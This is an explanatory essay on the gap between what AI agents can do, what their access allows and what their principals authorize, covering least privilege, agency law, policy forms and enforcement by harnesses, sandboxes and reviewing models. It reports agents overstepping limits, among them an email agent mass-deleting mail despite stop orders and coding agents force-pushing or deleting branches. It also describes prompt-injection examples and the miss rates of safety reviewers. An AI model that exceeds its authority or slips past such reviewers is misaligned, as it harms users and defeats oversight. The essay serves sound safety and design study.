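# The gap between what an AI system can do and what it is authorized to do

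## Capability, access and authority

An AI system's capability is what it could do successfully if nothing prevented it. Its authority is what the person or organization responsible for it has permitted it to do. The two seldom match, because owners often hold a system back from work it could do, and systems sometimes do things nobody permitted. Specialists in computer security, robotics and human supervision of machines have dealt with this mismatch for decades, under different names. The mismatch reached ordinary offices when developers gave language models tools for running programs, sending messages and changing files.

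For example, a user might ask an email assistant to go through an inbox and suggest what to delete. The assistant is able to delete messages, and its credentials (the password or digital token it uses to log in to the mail account) allow deletion, but the user has asked only for suggestions. No technical barrier prevents the assistant from deleting messages. They stay in the inbox because the model, which has the request among its inputs, does not issue the delete command.

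In February 2026 an arrangement of this kind failed for Summer Yue, a director of superintelligence at Meta. Yue had asked OpenClaw, a program that manages its user's mail and calendars, to suggest what to archive or delete from a large inbox, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The program began deleting mail in bulk anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and a screenshot of the exchange, which shows Yue asking the program at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing and ordering it to stop three times over the next three minutes. Meanwhile, it kept issuing commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

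The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session so that the rest fits into the model's limited working memory. The condensed version omitted the instruction. Yue admitted to a "rookie mistake" (Fortune, 2026). The mistake is easy to make, because the trial had shown both that the program could sort mail and that it would wait for approval, and only the second finding turned out to depend on the size of the inbox.

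### Agents and principals

OpenClaw is an agent, a term with no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently for a user, with Anthropic's, which stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Tools matter most for questions of authority, so "agent" here means an AI system with tools that let it act. The principal is the person or organization that the agent acts for and that sets its authority.

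Current research uses "principal" in much the same way. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) presents a benchmark built from real cases. It describes each case by the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions outside the assignment. In one run, an agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix. Because an agent can complete its task and still exceed its authority, as this one did, the benchmark scores completion and authorization separately. An unauthorized action can also be harmless. If Yue's agent had deleted only junk, it would still have done what Yue told it not to do.

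A principal is not always the same as a user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI system. For example, a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent is that agent's user. The chatbot has no authority of its own, so it can pass on no more than a person gave it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) makes this a rule by allowing each delegation to narrow authority but never widen it.

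### Two dimensions of autonomy

"Autonomous" can mean that a system manages without help or that it is free of outside control. *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2004), a paper by Jeffrey Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich, Hyuckchul Jung and colleagues on people and software agents working together, separates the two meanings. Its descriptive dimension covers what an actor is capable of doing in a given context, and its prescriptive dimension covers what policy permits or obliges the actor to do. A new employee who has keys to the whole building but doesn't know how to do the job has broad permission and little capability.

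The scheme sorts actions into overlapping sets. *Possible* actions are those that some actor could plausibly carry out in the current context. *Performable* actions are the ones a particular actor is capable of, given its abilities and the resources at hand. *Permitted* actions are those that policy allows that actor. The *available* actions are both possible and permitted, and the *achievable* ones are those among the available actions that the actor can also perform. For an actor working alone:

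available = possible ∩ permitted

achievable = available ∩ performable

Suppose a user permits an email assistant to recover a message that the server purged last year. The action is possible because the mail administrator could do it, and it is available because the user also permits it. The assistant cannot do it alone, so it is not independently achievable, though it may be jointly achievable if the administrator helps. Obligation is separate from permission. Policy may require an action, such as reporting every deletion, so an actor can neglect a duty as well as exceed its permissions.

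Because the dimensions are separate, a designer can change one without changing the other. Feng and colleagues base their argument on this separation. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice developers make, while others see it as something that comes with capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Autonomy can also be high in an agent that can do very little, such as one that runs unattended all day with only a calculator as a tool.

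### Three sets

Bradshaw's performable actions combine two things that are worth separating in software, namely skill and keys. An assistant with no credentials for sending mail cannot send any. Neither can an assistant too weak to operate the mail program. The first, though, gains the ability the moment somebody pastes in a new token, while the second needs a better model. So it helps to extend the scheme to three sets:

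- C, capability: what the system could do successfully if nothing prevented it.
- X, access: what its tools, credentials and surroundings technically let it do.
- A, authority: what its principal has permitted it to do.

Here is the email assistant again, with six actions. Its credentials cover everything except sending.

| Action | In C | In X | In A | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | yes | yes | yes | nothing; the user permits it |
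| Search | yes | yes | yes | nothing; the user permits it |
| Draft | yes | yes | yes | nothing; the user permits it |
| Archive | yes | yes | no | only the agent's restraint |
| Delete | yes | yes | no | only the agent's restraint |
| Send | yes | no | no | the credentials |

Withheld capability is whatever lies in C and not in A, written C \ A. Here it is {archive, delete, send}. Excess access, X \ A, is {archive, delete}. What the assistant can actually carry out is C ∩ X, the first five actions, and the part of that which nobody authorized is

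(C ∩ X) \ A = {archive, delete}.

The user has authorized neither sending nor deleting, but the restriction on sending is more secure because the mail server will reject any attempt, whatever the model outputs. Deletion is prevented only by the model's tendency, given its instructions, not to issue the command. In Yue's case, a routine memory-saving step removed the instruction, and no other safeguard was in place. *Access Control for Agentic AI* holds that an agent may act only within a standing grant of authority, and that alignment (the model's disposition to do what people want) is no substitute for one.

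The sets simplify a good deal. "Delete" is a single entry in the table, whereas Yue's actual instruction allowed deletion after a go-ahead and forbade it before. To handle such cases one has to list "delete after approval" and "delete unasked" as different actions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, offers a fuller treatment, in which authority has several dimensions at once, among them resources, numerical limits, approvals and the right to delegate. Authority A is contained in authority B, written A ≼ B, when A is no more permissive than B in any dimension. It follows that every request q that satisfies A also satisfies B:

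{q : q ⊨ A} ⊆ {q : q ⊨ B}.

Sometimes neither of two assistants has more authority than the other, even though their authority differs. For example, one is allowed to delete ten newsletters a day without asking, while another can delete any message once the user approves. Similarly, when an owner replaces an agent's spending limit with an approval step, there may be no answer to whether the agent's authority has grown.

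Owners often do not know what X contains. Suppose the assistant's credentials also open the user's calendar. The assistant could then add a note to an invitation, which the guests would receive as email. Sending was therefore in X all along, through the calendar, and the last row of the table was wrong.

### Why capability can grow while authority stays put

Suppose the vendor then replaces the assistant's model with a better one that can also operate the mail service's settings. C gains a seventh action, creating a rule that forwards all incoming mail to another address. A does not change, because the user has made no new decision. X does not change either if the credentials already covered the settings, since the old model had this permission but was not capable enough to use it. In that case, (C ∩ X) \ A is now {archive, delete, forward}.

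Shajari extends the point to agents that learn on the job by rewriting their own prompts, skills or memory. Such an agent keeps its name and credentials while its abilities change, and Shajari argues that nobody should assume its old authority still holds after a change that affects the grounds for it. Authority can also shrink when the agent hasn't changed. If an owner approved a trading agent on assumptions about volatility and liquidity, and a market disruption makes those assumptions false, the owner no longer has grounds to let it trade alone. Shajari would then limit it to smaller positions, require human approval or let it only make recommendations. The tests of the proposal cover one simulated trading set-up, but the reasoning does not depend on them.

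All this assumes that any action the user hasn't mentioned is unauthorized. If the user had told the assistant "do anything except delete", then on a literal reading, forwarding would have fallen inside A the day the new model arrived. The security literature settled on the opposite default. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) advised designers to start from no access and state the conditions that allow it, because people will overlook some items in a large system, and it is safer if those items are locked.

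The same paper gave the classic statement of least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. In the notation above, the owner should shrink X until X \ A is empty. For the email assistant, that means credentials that can read and draft but cannot archive or delete. With those credentials, Yue's agent could not have deleted any mail even after losing its instruction. Saltzer and Schroeder justified the principle mainly as protection against accident and error, and less as protection against malice. It limits the damage when something goes wrong and leaves fewer programs to examine afterwards. Because agents choose their own way of doing a job, *Access Control for Agentic AI* adds a step, which is to compare the workable plans by how much authority each needs before trimming the permissions. For example, an assistant could list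 the messages it suggests removing, which requires no power to change the mailbox, or move them into a folder for review, which does.

The 1975 paper uses two words in senses that can confuse a modern reader. A "principal" is the entity that receives authorizations, which is closer to the agent's account than to the agent's owner. A "capability" is an unforgeable digital ticket that proves a right of access, so having a capability in this sense means having permission.

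### Gaps that owners intend

A gap between C and A is often the right arrangement. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an airline whose reservation clerks may make and cancel bookings but may not print the list of everyone booked on a flight. The clerks are able to print the list, but the airline withholds permission so that police requests for it go to the proper level of management. Having more skilled clerks would not be a reason to change the rule.

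*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs for governing deployed robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its setting: the site, the people there, the regulations and the supervision. Being able to administer medication does not give a robot permission to do so in a clinic. If a care-home resident asks a robot for insulin, Eide and Holt want it to decline and fetch a nurse. They argue that the distinction matters more as systems improve, because a robot that works alone for long periods can go wrong for longer before anyone notices, so giving it more autonomy should require more evidence.

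Eide and Holt go too far in calling capability "invariant" from one site to the next. A robot that reliably carries trays down a hospital corridor may well fail in a cluttered flat. Eide and Holt's own rules allow for this by not counting evidence from institutions toward permission to work in private homes. This variation gives the owner another reason to leave a gap between capability and authority. C can only be estimated from tests, and where a mistake would do serious harm, it makes sense to authorize less than the estimate.

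Some gaps exist for the benefit of the person using the system. Feng and colleagues give the example of a language learner who should write the sentences themselves, however well the agent could translate them. Any gap means that the system does less work than it could. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for autonomy that models could handle but do not exercise in practice.

### Degrees of automation

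So far each action has been either inside A or outside it. An older tradition instead grades how much of a decision the machine takes over. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied supervisory control of remotely operated underwater vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In supervisory control, a person directs and watches a machine that handles part of the work by itself. Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, contains a ten-level scale that later writers on automation have copied and adapted.

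At level 1 the human makes the whole decision and the computer only carries it out. At level 2 the computer helps by working out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the human may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer carries out the selected action if the human approves, and at level 6 it informs the human early enough to stop the action. From level 7 upward the computer does the whole job. At level 7 it must report afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides the human should know. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job.

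A level describes how involved the person is in a decision, but not which decisions the machine may make, so a complete grant of authority must specify both the set of permitted actions and the level at which the machine may take them. The email assistant that offers a list of suggestions works at level 3. Yue's instruction put OpenClaw at level 5 for archiving and deleting. After that instruction was lost, the program ran at about level 7, deleting first and posting each command to the chat as it went.

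## How the limits of authority are written down

Once an owner has decided what an agent may do, they must put the decision into a form that software can check or the agent can follow. The usual forms, each of which specifies only part of the decision, are roles, lists of allowed or forbidden actions, limits on amounts and recipients, duties such as asking first, and instructions in plain language.

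Bradshaw and colleagues, whose 2004 paper separated what an actor can do from what policy permits, divide policies into four kinds. A positive authorization permits an action, and a negative authorization forbids one. A positive obligation requires an action when some event or condition triggers it, and a negative obligation waives such a requirement. A customer-support agent might have one of each: it may issue refunds, it must not change a customer's saved card, and it must log every refund, but a waiver exempts refunds under $5 from logging.

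### One refund policy in different forms

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints. The agent may give goodwill refunds of up to $50, meaning money returned as an apology when the shop has let a customer down. The shop's payment system, however, offers only one permission for billing. Whoever holds it can refund any amount to any card, make new charges and cancel unpaid invoices. The owner wants to prevent six things in particular:

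- a new charge to a customer's card
- a single refund of $400
- the cancellation of a $400 invoice
- a $40 refund to a card that did not pay for the order
- ten refunds of $45 on one order
- a $40 refund to a customer who has no complaint

The table assumes that software applies each checkable rule exactly, and that the agent itself may be mistaken or deceived.

| Form | The policy as written | Unwanted actions it still admits |
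|---|---|---|
| Role or scope | Support agents hold the billing permission. | All six |
| Deny rules | Refuse new charges and refunds above $50. | The canceled invoice, the wrong card, the repeated refunds, the refund without a complaint |
| Allow rule | Permit refunds and refuse everything else. | The $400 refund, the wrong card, the repeated refunds, the refund without a complaint |
| Allow rule with limits | Permit refunds of at most $50 to the card that paid. | The repeated refunds, the refund without a complaint |
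| The same with a total | As above, and at most $50 per order in all. | The refund without a complaint |
| Duty to ask | Get a supervisor's approval before each use of the billing permission. | Any that the supervisor approves by mistake |
| Duty to report | Report each use of the billing permission the same day. | All six, but the owner hears of them |
| Plain language | "You may give goodwill refunds of up to $50 when we have let a customer down." | Possibly all six, depending on the model |

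Role-based access lets anyone with a given role use a whole class of operations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes it from two finer schemes. Attribute-based access also takes account of the object, the action and the circumstances. Relationship-based access depends on how the parties are connected, so an agent might see only the customers assigned to it. Programs usually receive scopes, which are labels on a credential that name the operations it covers. OAuth, the standard way of letting one program act for a user in another service, uses scopes. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) argues that such a scope covers transfers in general even when the user's task implies only one transfer, such as $100 to Bob.

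The shop's payment system recognizes only one permission, so defining more roles will not help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests placing a typed service, which accepts only requests of a fixed form, in front of a platform like this. Only the service would hold the shop's billing credential, and it would offer the agent a single operation, "goodwill refund", with fields for the order, the amount and the reason. The shop could then apply the narrower rules in the table within that service.

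Deny rules cover only what their writer thought of. Canceling a $400 invoice costs the shop as much as refunding $400, but an owner thinking about refunds may not think of invoices. The allow rule blocks the cancellation even if nobody foresaw it, which is the advantage of Saltzer and Schroeder's default of no access. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) reports that coding agents routinely reverse that default, because an installed agent inherits its user's access to files, credentials and the network.

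Limits on amount, recipient, time or place restrict how the agent uses an operation that it is allowed to use. The shop could accept refunds only within 30 days of purchase, or only on domestic orders. Rules for the use of weapons also set limits of time and area. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, write a permission of this kind as a pair (e, φ), where e is a type of effect and φ is a test on the details of the request. For the shop,

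e = refund

φ = (amount ≤ $50) and (card = the card that paid)

The test φ applies to one request at a time, so ten refunds of $45 can each pass and the customer receives $450. To prevent this, the shop has to keep a running total, which is easy if every refund goes through the same service. It is harder when several agents can spend on the same customer through different services and none of them has the full total. Surapani and colleagues name limits on totals and enforcement while the agent is running as the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

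Other conditions govern the order of an agent's actions or the combination of its permissions. The policies in *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system for authorizing agents' tool calls, tie each tool to a finite set of permitted tasks, require certain information-gathering steps before a change, and forbid an agent to hold dangerous pairs of permissions at once. The shop could require its agent to open the complaint record before refunding anything. It could also forbid the agent to hold permissions both to issue refunds and to edit saved cards, since the two together might let it redirect money. But the complaint may be false, since the record shows only that somebody made it.

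A duty to ask first moves the decision to a supervisor but does not specify how the supervisor should decide. A duty to report does not prevent mistakes, but it gives the shop a chance to correct them. Software can enforce a prohibition by refusing a forbidden refund, but it cannot make an agent fulfill a duty to report accurately. The shop can avoid relying on the agent's report by having the refund service write the log.

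Plain language is the only form in the table that expresses the purpose of the refunds, since no field in a payment record shows whether the shop has let somebody down. But the instruction does not specify whether the $50 applies to each refund, each order or each customer, or whether a parcel that arrives a day late counts. The agent must also retain the instruction, which Yue's email agent failed to do. And the wording of a request may not be enough to decide whether to carry it out. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of authorization in context, includes two cases that have the same user prompt, tool and resource, and differ only in who the caller is and therefore which permissions the session holds.

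### Express and implied authority

People who work for others also receive incomplete instructions, and the law of agency, which governs one person (the agent) acting on behalf of another (the principal), has rules for interpreting them. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American law, an agent has actual authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, divides actual authority into express authority, which covers what the principal directed the agent to do, and implied authority, which covers whatever is necessary or incidental to that. A person told to drive a package across the country may therefore buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, even if the instructions didn't mention it.

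Implied authority has limits. Open Casebook describes a lawyer, hired for tax and estate planning, who signed an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it. But the textbook publisher Lumen Learning points out that without any implied authority, no one could use an agent efficiently, because describing the agent's duties in full would take too much effort.

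Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, illustrate the doctrine of express and implied authority with an errand. A principal tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. The agent pays UPS $95 even though the Postal Service charges $75, because the mail has been unreliable lately. That choice is probably within the agent's implied authority. Spending $150 would exceed the express limit, and the agent might have to pay the extra $50. Riedl and Desai stress that software is different because nobody can fine a program or make it pay damages. The doctrine can therefore help interpret an AI agent's instructions, but the AI agent doesn't face the threat of liability that gives human agents a reason to be careful.

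Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system in the company's coding agent, raises a similar question about branches. A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and copies may exist on a programmer's own machine and on a server the team shares. When a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", it listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

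The user expressly asked only for old branches to be tidied up. Tidying usually involves some deletion, so a reasonable person would infer authority to delete something. It is much less clear whether "old" means finished or merely untouched for months, and whether the user meant the server's copies or only the local ones. What the request implies depends on the project as well as the wording. If the user works alone and has already merged everything into the main version, deleting all the old branches may be exactly what they wanted. On a shared project, a careful colleague would ask first, because some of the branches may hold other people's unfinished work.

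Anthropic defines an agent's authority more narrowly than agency law does. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to screen the agent's actions, and Anthropic instructs that model to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, "clean up my branches" does not authorize a batch deletion. Anthropic then lists exceptions, such as installing packages the project already declares, and in effect spells out some implied authority in advance.

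The screening model still let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change awaiting review) as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history.

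The measured violation rate also depends on where the evaluator draws the boundary. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) scored the same agent runs under four policies. The violation rate was 15.2% under the default policy and did not change when the evaluators excused minor bookkeeping, which removed only 12 of 421 flagged changes. It fell to 13.3% when they excused any extra operation on a record the agent was already authorized to change, and to 7.6% when they counted only changes visible to outsiders. Under this last policy, the most lenient, the rate was 27.3% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and 2.0% on tasks with other kinds of trap.

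### Deriving permissions from the task

If no owner can list the right permissions for every task in advance, software might work them out from each request. A coding agent asked to fix a failing test needs to edit some source files, but it doesn't need to change the pipeline that builds and releases the program. Let N be the accesses that a task needs and P the permissions that the software grants. Two errors are possible:

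N \ P = needed access withheld

P \ N = unneeded access granted

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) tests whether language models can draw this boundary. Its benchmark, AuthBench, contains 120 realistic command-line tasks. Given the instruction and the environment, the model must produce a policy that states which files the agent may read, write or execute. Human reviewers checked the correct permissions for each task. Programs test whether the task still works under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

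Leading models often wrote policies that were both too tight and too broad, leaving out permissions that a later step required and granting others that were sensitive or unused. Extra reasoning did not correct this but made each model err more consistently in one of these directions.

The study attributes the problem to making the model find all the necessary accesses and reject all the unnecessary ones in a single pass. Its remedy is to have the model first simulate the task step by step and list every access it might need, then check whether the task justifies each one and how sensitive it is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for the models that had been too restrictive, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

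Bouras and colleagues measured how a derived policy affects a working agent. Their system, CapScope, is meant to defend against prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text that the agent will read. Before the agent can open any file, a separate model call is given only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the job will need. The software checks this prediction and then freezes it. A planted instruction can still change what the agent tries to do, but it cannot expand the agent's permissions.

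The researchers ran five program-repair tasks with planted instructions, 75 runs for each of four arrangements. The planted action took effect in 3 of 75 runs under CapScope and in 33 to 47 under the alternatives. CapScope completed 68 repairs and the others completed 68 to 72, so withholding access reduced the number of repairs by at most four. The test covered only five small tasks, and Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction can be too broad or too narrow. Freezing the permissions also does not prevent misuse of a permission that the task needs.

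It is also possible to train the agent to use less authority. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, score each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a wide area, and leaving lasting effects. The vector z_used holds the highest score that the agent reached on each dimension during a task. The vector z_req holds what the researchers judged sufficient for the task. The excess, calculated separately for each dimension, is

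Δ = max(z_used − z_req, 0).

Training penalized a small model for using excess authority and rewarded it for completing tasks. On 500 tasks kept out of training, the share of attempts in which the model used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Its task success also rose, so it had not simply learned to refuse. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test set, the model from that run completed about 98% of tasks safely, and the models from the other two about 86%. The researchers also decided beforehand what level of authority was sufficient for each task. An owner would still have to do this for a new request.

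An owner can test which permissions a recurring task needs. *Aletheia* (2026) runs the same coding task twice from the same starting files, once with all the requested permissions and once with one of them removed. If the result passes the same tests both times, the task did not need that permission. This conclusion is only as reliable as the tests, and a permission that matters in one case out of a hundred will look unnecessary in the other ninety-nine.

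### Fixed rules and interpreted instructions

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that explicit constraints should determine an agent's authority. It traces several kinds of attack to agents using real authority based on a model's judgement, which may be wrong or manipulated. Better attack detection reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise holds that a prohibition in a prompt provides no isolation. The owner can also test a fixed rule. The shop could attempt refunds of $51 and $50 with the agent's own credentials and confirm that the service refuses the first and allows the second.

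The reply is that nobody can write rules for every situation. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) contrasts a chess program, whose goal and legal moves its designers can specify completely, with a self-driving car. The car's designers would have to specify whether it should take the fastest route or the shortest, whether it should avoid tolls, and how to balance safety against making the trip, since a car that never left the garage would be perfectly safe. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) concludes that AI agents will have to interpret their instructions and use discretion, as human agents do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) adds that a useful agent needs authority that can change during a task. Under the refund rules, for example, a customer who has closed the card used for the order cannot receive a $40 refund, even though the owner would gladly give it.

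Fixed rules also depend on someone interpreting the owner's wishes correctly when writing them, since software that applies a rule perfectly will also apply its mistakes. *Reparo* (2026) had language models write access policies in three formal languages and compared the resulting decisions with the intended ones. The two matched for 98.2 to 99.6% of test requests in OpenFGA, 82.0 to 86.5% in Cedar and 76.3 to 80.2% in Rego. Agreement was lower in the languages whose decisions depend on more conditions.

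Even CapScope relies on a model to interpret the request and predict the permissions. But it does this once, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have planted, and produces a list that a person could inspect. An agent that interprets its instructions as it works can take account of what it finds, but it is also exposed to anything an outsider has planted.

This suggests a way to divide the refund policy. The owner knows the right amount, card and total per order in advance, so fixed rules can cover them. Deciding whether the shop has let a customer down requires judgement from a model or a person. With a cap of $50 per order, the owner can afford occasional mistakes by the model in that judgement. But across 10,000 orders, the same cap would allow $500,000 in refunds, so the owner should add a daily limit on total refunds.

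## How software enforces the limits

A language model cannot run a command or send a message by itself, because it only produces text. To use a tool, it outputs a structured request that names the tool and specifies its inputs. A program around the model, called the harness, reads the request and carries it out. An owner can therefore limit which tools the model is given, which requests the harness carries out, what a command can do while it runs, and what the service receiving the request allows.

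Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a proposed code change and put it on the team's server. The model responds with a request to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). The command is a force-push, which would replace the server's copy of the branch with the developer's copy. If a colleague has added work to the branch that the developer's copy lacks, the force-push would remove it.

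### From the request to the server

At the start of a session, the harness gives the model a description of each tool. Without a tool for shell commands, the agent could not request the force-push. Anthropic's documentation for developers building on Claude Code distinguishes between hiding a tool from the model and refusing calls to it. Both prevent the action, but hiding the tool also keeps the agent from wasting effort on calls the harness will refuse. Microsoft recommends a curated set of tools for each agent, with explicit permission for high-impact operations. This suits an office assistant with a dozen narrow tools, but a coding agent needs the shell to build and test programs, and that one tool can perform thousands of actions.

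The harness next compares the request with its stored rules. In Claude Code, these rules can deny an action, allow it, or require the user's approval. The harness checks deny rules before allow rules and the session's general settings, so a permissive setting cannot override a prohibition. If the developer has stored a rule against force-pushes, the harness blocks the command at this step.

Stored rules match things like commands, file paths and web domains, so they cannot check every condition an owner cares about. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), which compares developers' written security instructions with the controls built into a coding agent, gives the example "never commit secrets". No permission pattern inspects a file's content for secrets. "Never overwrite a colleague's work" is hard to enforce for a similar reason, since the text of the command doesn't show what the colleague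 has done.

If no rule settles whether to allow a request, the harness can send it to a person or a second model for review. The second model can take the conversation into account, and might detect that the developer asked for a tidy-up and never mentioned replacing anything on the server.

Once the command is approved, the harness runs it, often inside a sandbox, a restricted environment whose limits the operating system enforces. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one that lets commands change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved servers. The same limits apply to any program that a command starts. They would probably not stop the force-push, because the agent needs to reach the team's server to do its job. According to Anthropic's guide to sandboxes, the built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not the agent's file-editing tools or its connections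 to outside tools. To restrict those as well, an owner has to run the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine.

Finally, the command reaches the server, which checks the agent's credentials and rejects the push if they are read-only. In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the developer's real credential outside the sandbox and gives the agent a limited one. A proxy checks the limited credential and confirms that the push is going to the configured branch, then attaches the real one. Microsoft advises every service to repeat such checks on each call instead of relying on an earlier layer. It also recommends granting extra privileges only for as long as a task needs them.

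No single point on this path is the best place for a check. Surapani and colleagues observe that a check close to the model has more information about the task, while a check close to the resource has firmer control. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one of the invitations contains planted text asking the assistant to email salary information to an outside address. A check with access to the task's history can refuse the email because the user authorized only reading and because the instruction to send it came from an invitation. The email service can base its decision only on a valid credential and an external recipient, so it must either refuse all external mail or let this message through.

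### Limits that block and limits that judge

A missing tool, a narrow credential and a closed network connection all reduce the agent's access, which makes some actions impossible whatever the model outputs. A reviewing model leaves an action possible and decides whether to allow it, so one wrong decision lets it through. A deny rule is closer to a limit on access, because the harness applies it mechanically and the owner can test it, but it covers only the requests that match its pattern.

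*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) used four coding agents to test a written rules file and a gate that blocks forbidden requests. The gate blocked requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one run, an agent attempted a destructive purge seven times, and the gate blocked every request before it reached the service. Agents crossed the boundary in 4 of the 60 runs that had neither the gate nor the study's stricter rules. The agents therefore usually stayed within the boundary on their own, but only the gate could ensure that an attempt to cross it had no effect.

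Anthropic's current documentation makes the same distinction for Claude Code. If a user writes "don't push", the reviewing model treats this as a reason to block pushes. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, so the instruction can be lost if compaction removes the message. Summer Yue's email agent lost its instruction to wait in this way. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who wants a "hard guarantee".

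Fixed limits, though, cannot adapt to circumstances. A rule against force-pushes would also stop a developer who needs to force-push to a private branch. This is the main argument for having a model review an agent's actions. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe the reviewing model that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, and say that it "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

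Codex relies on its sandbox first. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the sandbox limits what the agent can touch, usually to the current project with the network turned off, while a separate policy determines when the agent must ask for approval. A reviewing model handles requests to go beyond the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer denied seven. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

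Even a good reviewer cannot always tell from the text of a command what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. Each project defines which files to clear out, so the command could delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

The Caper system runs each command in a container after saving the container's state. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read and which connections it attempted, and sends a short report to a reviewing model. Caper keeps the result if the reviewer approves and restores the saved state if not. On 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six other systems. Caper can only undo changes inside the container, so it turns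 off outside network access. It could not try out a developer's force-push, which would take effect on another machine.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is a useful case because Anthropic published both its design and its error rates. The first published version, from 2026, sorts proposed actions into three tiers. The first tier contains tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and actions permitted by the user's own allow rules. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. The second tier contains edits to files in the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Actions in these two tiers go ahead without review. The third tier contains everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, and a reviewing model checks these actions.

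The review has two steps. First, a fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it passes the action, the action runs. If not, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. The two prompts differ only in the last instruction, so the system can reuse most of the processing from the first step.

The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve something. It also removes the output of tools, where planted instructions are most likely to appear. Without that output, the reviewer cannot tell, for example, whether the number of a job the agent asks to cancel came from a search or was made up by the agent. Anthropic tried including the removed material, but the reviewer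 then did worse on overeager actions, in which an agent pursues the user's goal by doing more than the user authorized. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic tested the filter alone and both steps together:

| Test | Cases | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
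| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower step reviews only the actions the filter has flagged, so it can release an action but cannot catch one the filter let through. Adding it could therefore reduce wrongful blocks and increase misses, but not the reverse.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to an owner because it comes from real work, but it is also the least certain. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter, so the miss rate may be higher on new cases.

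The figure for data leaks has a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%. But Anthropic generated those leaks for the test, and a large number of artificial cases cannot show how well the reviewer handles real ones.

### Why most misses concerned consent

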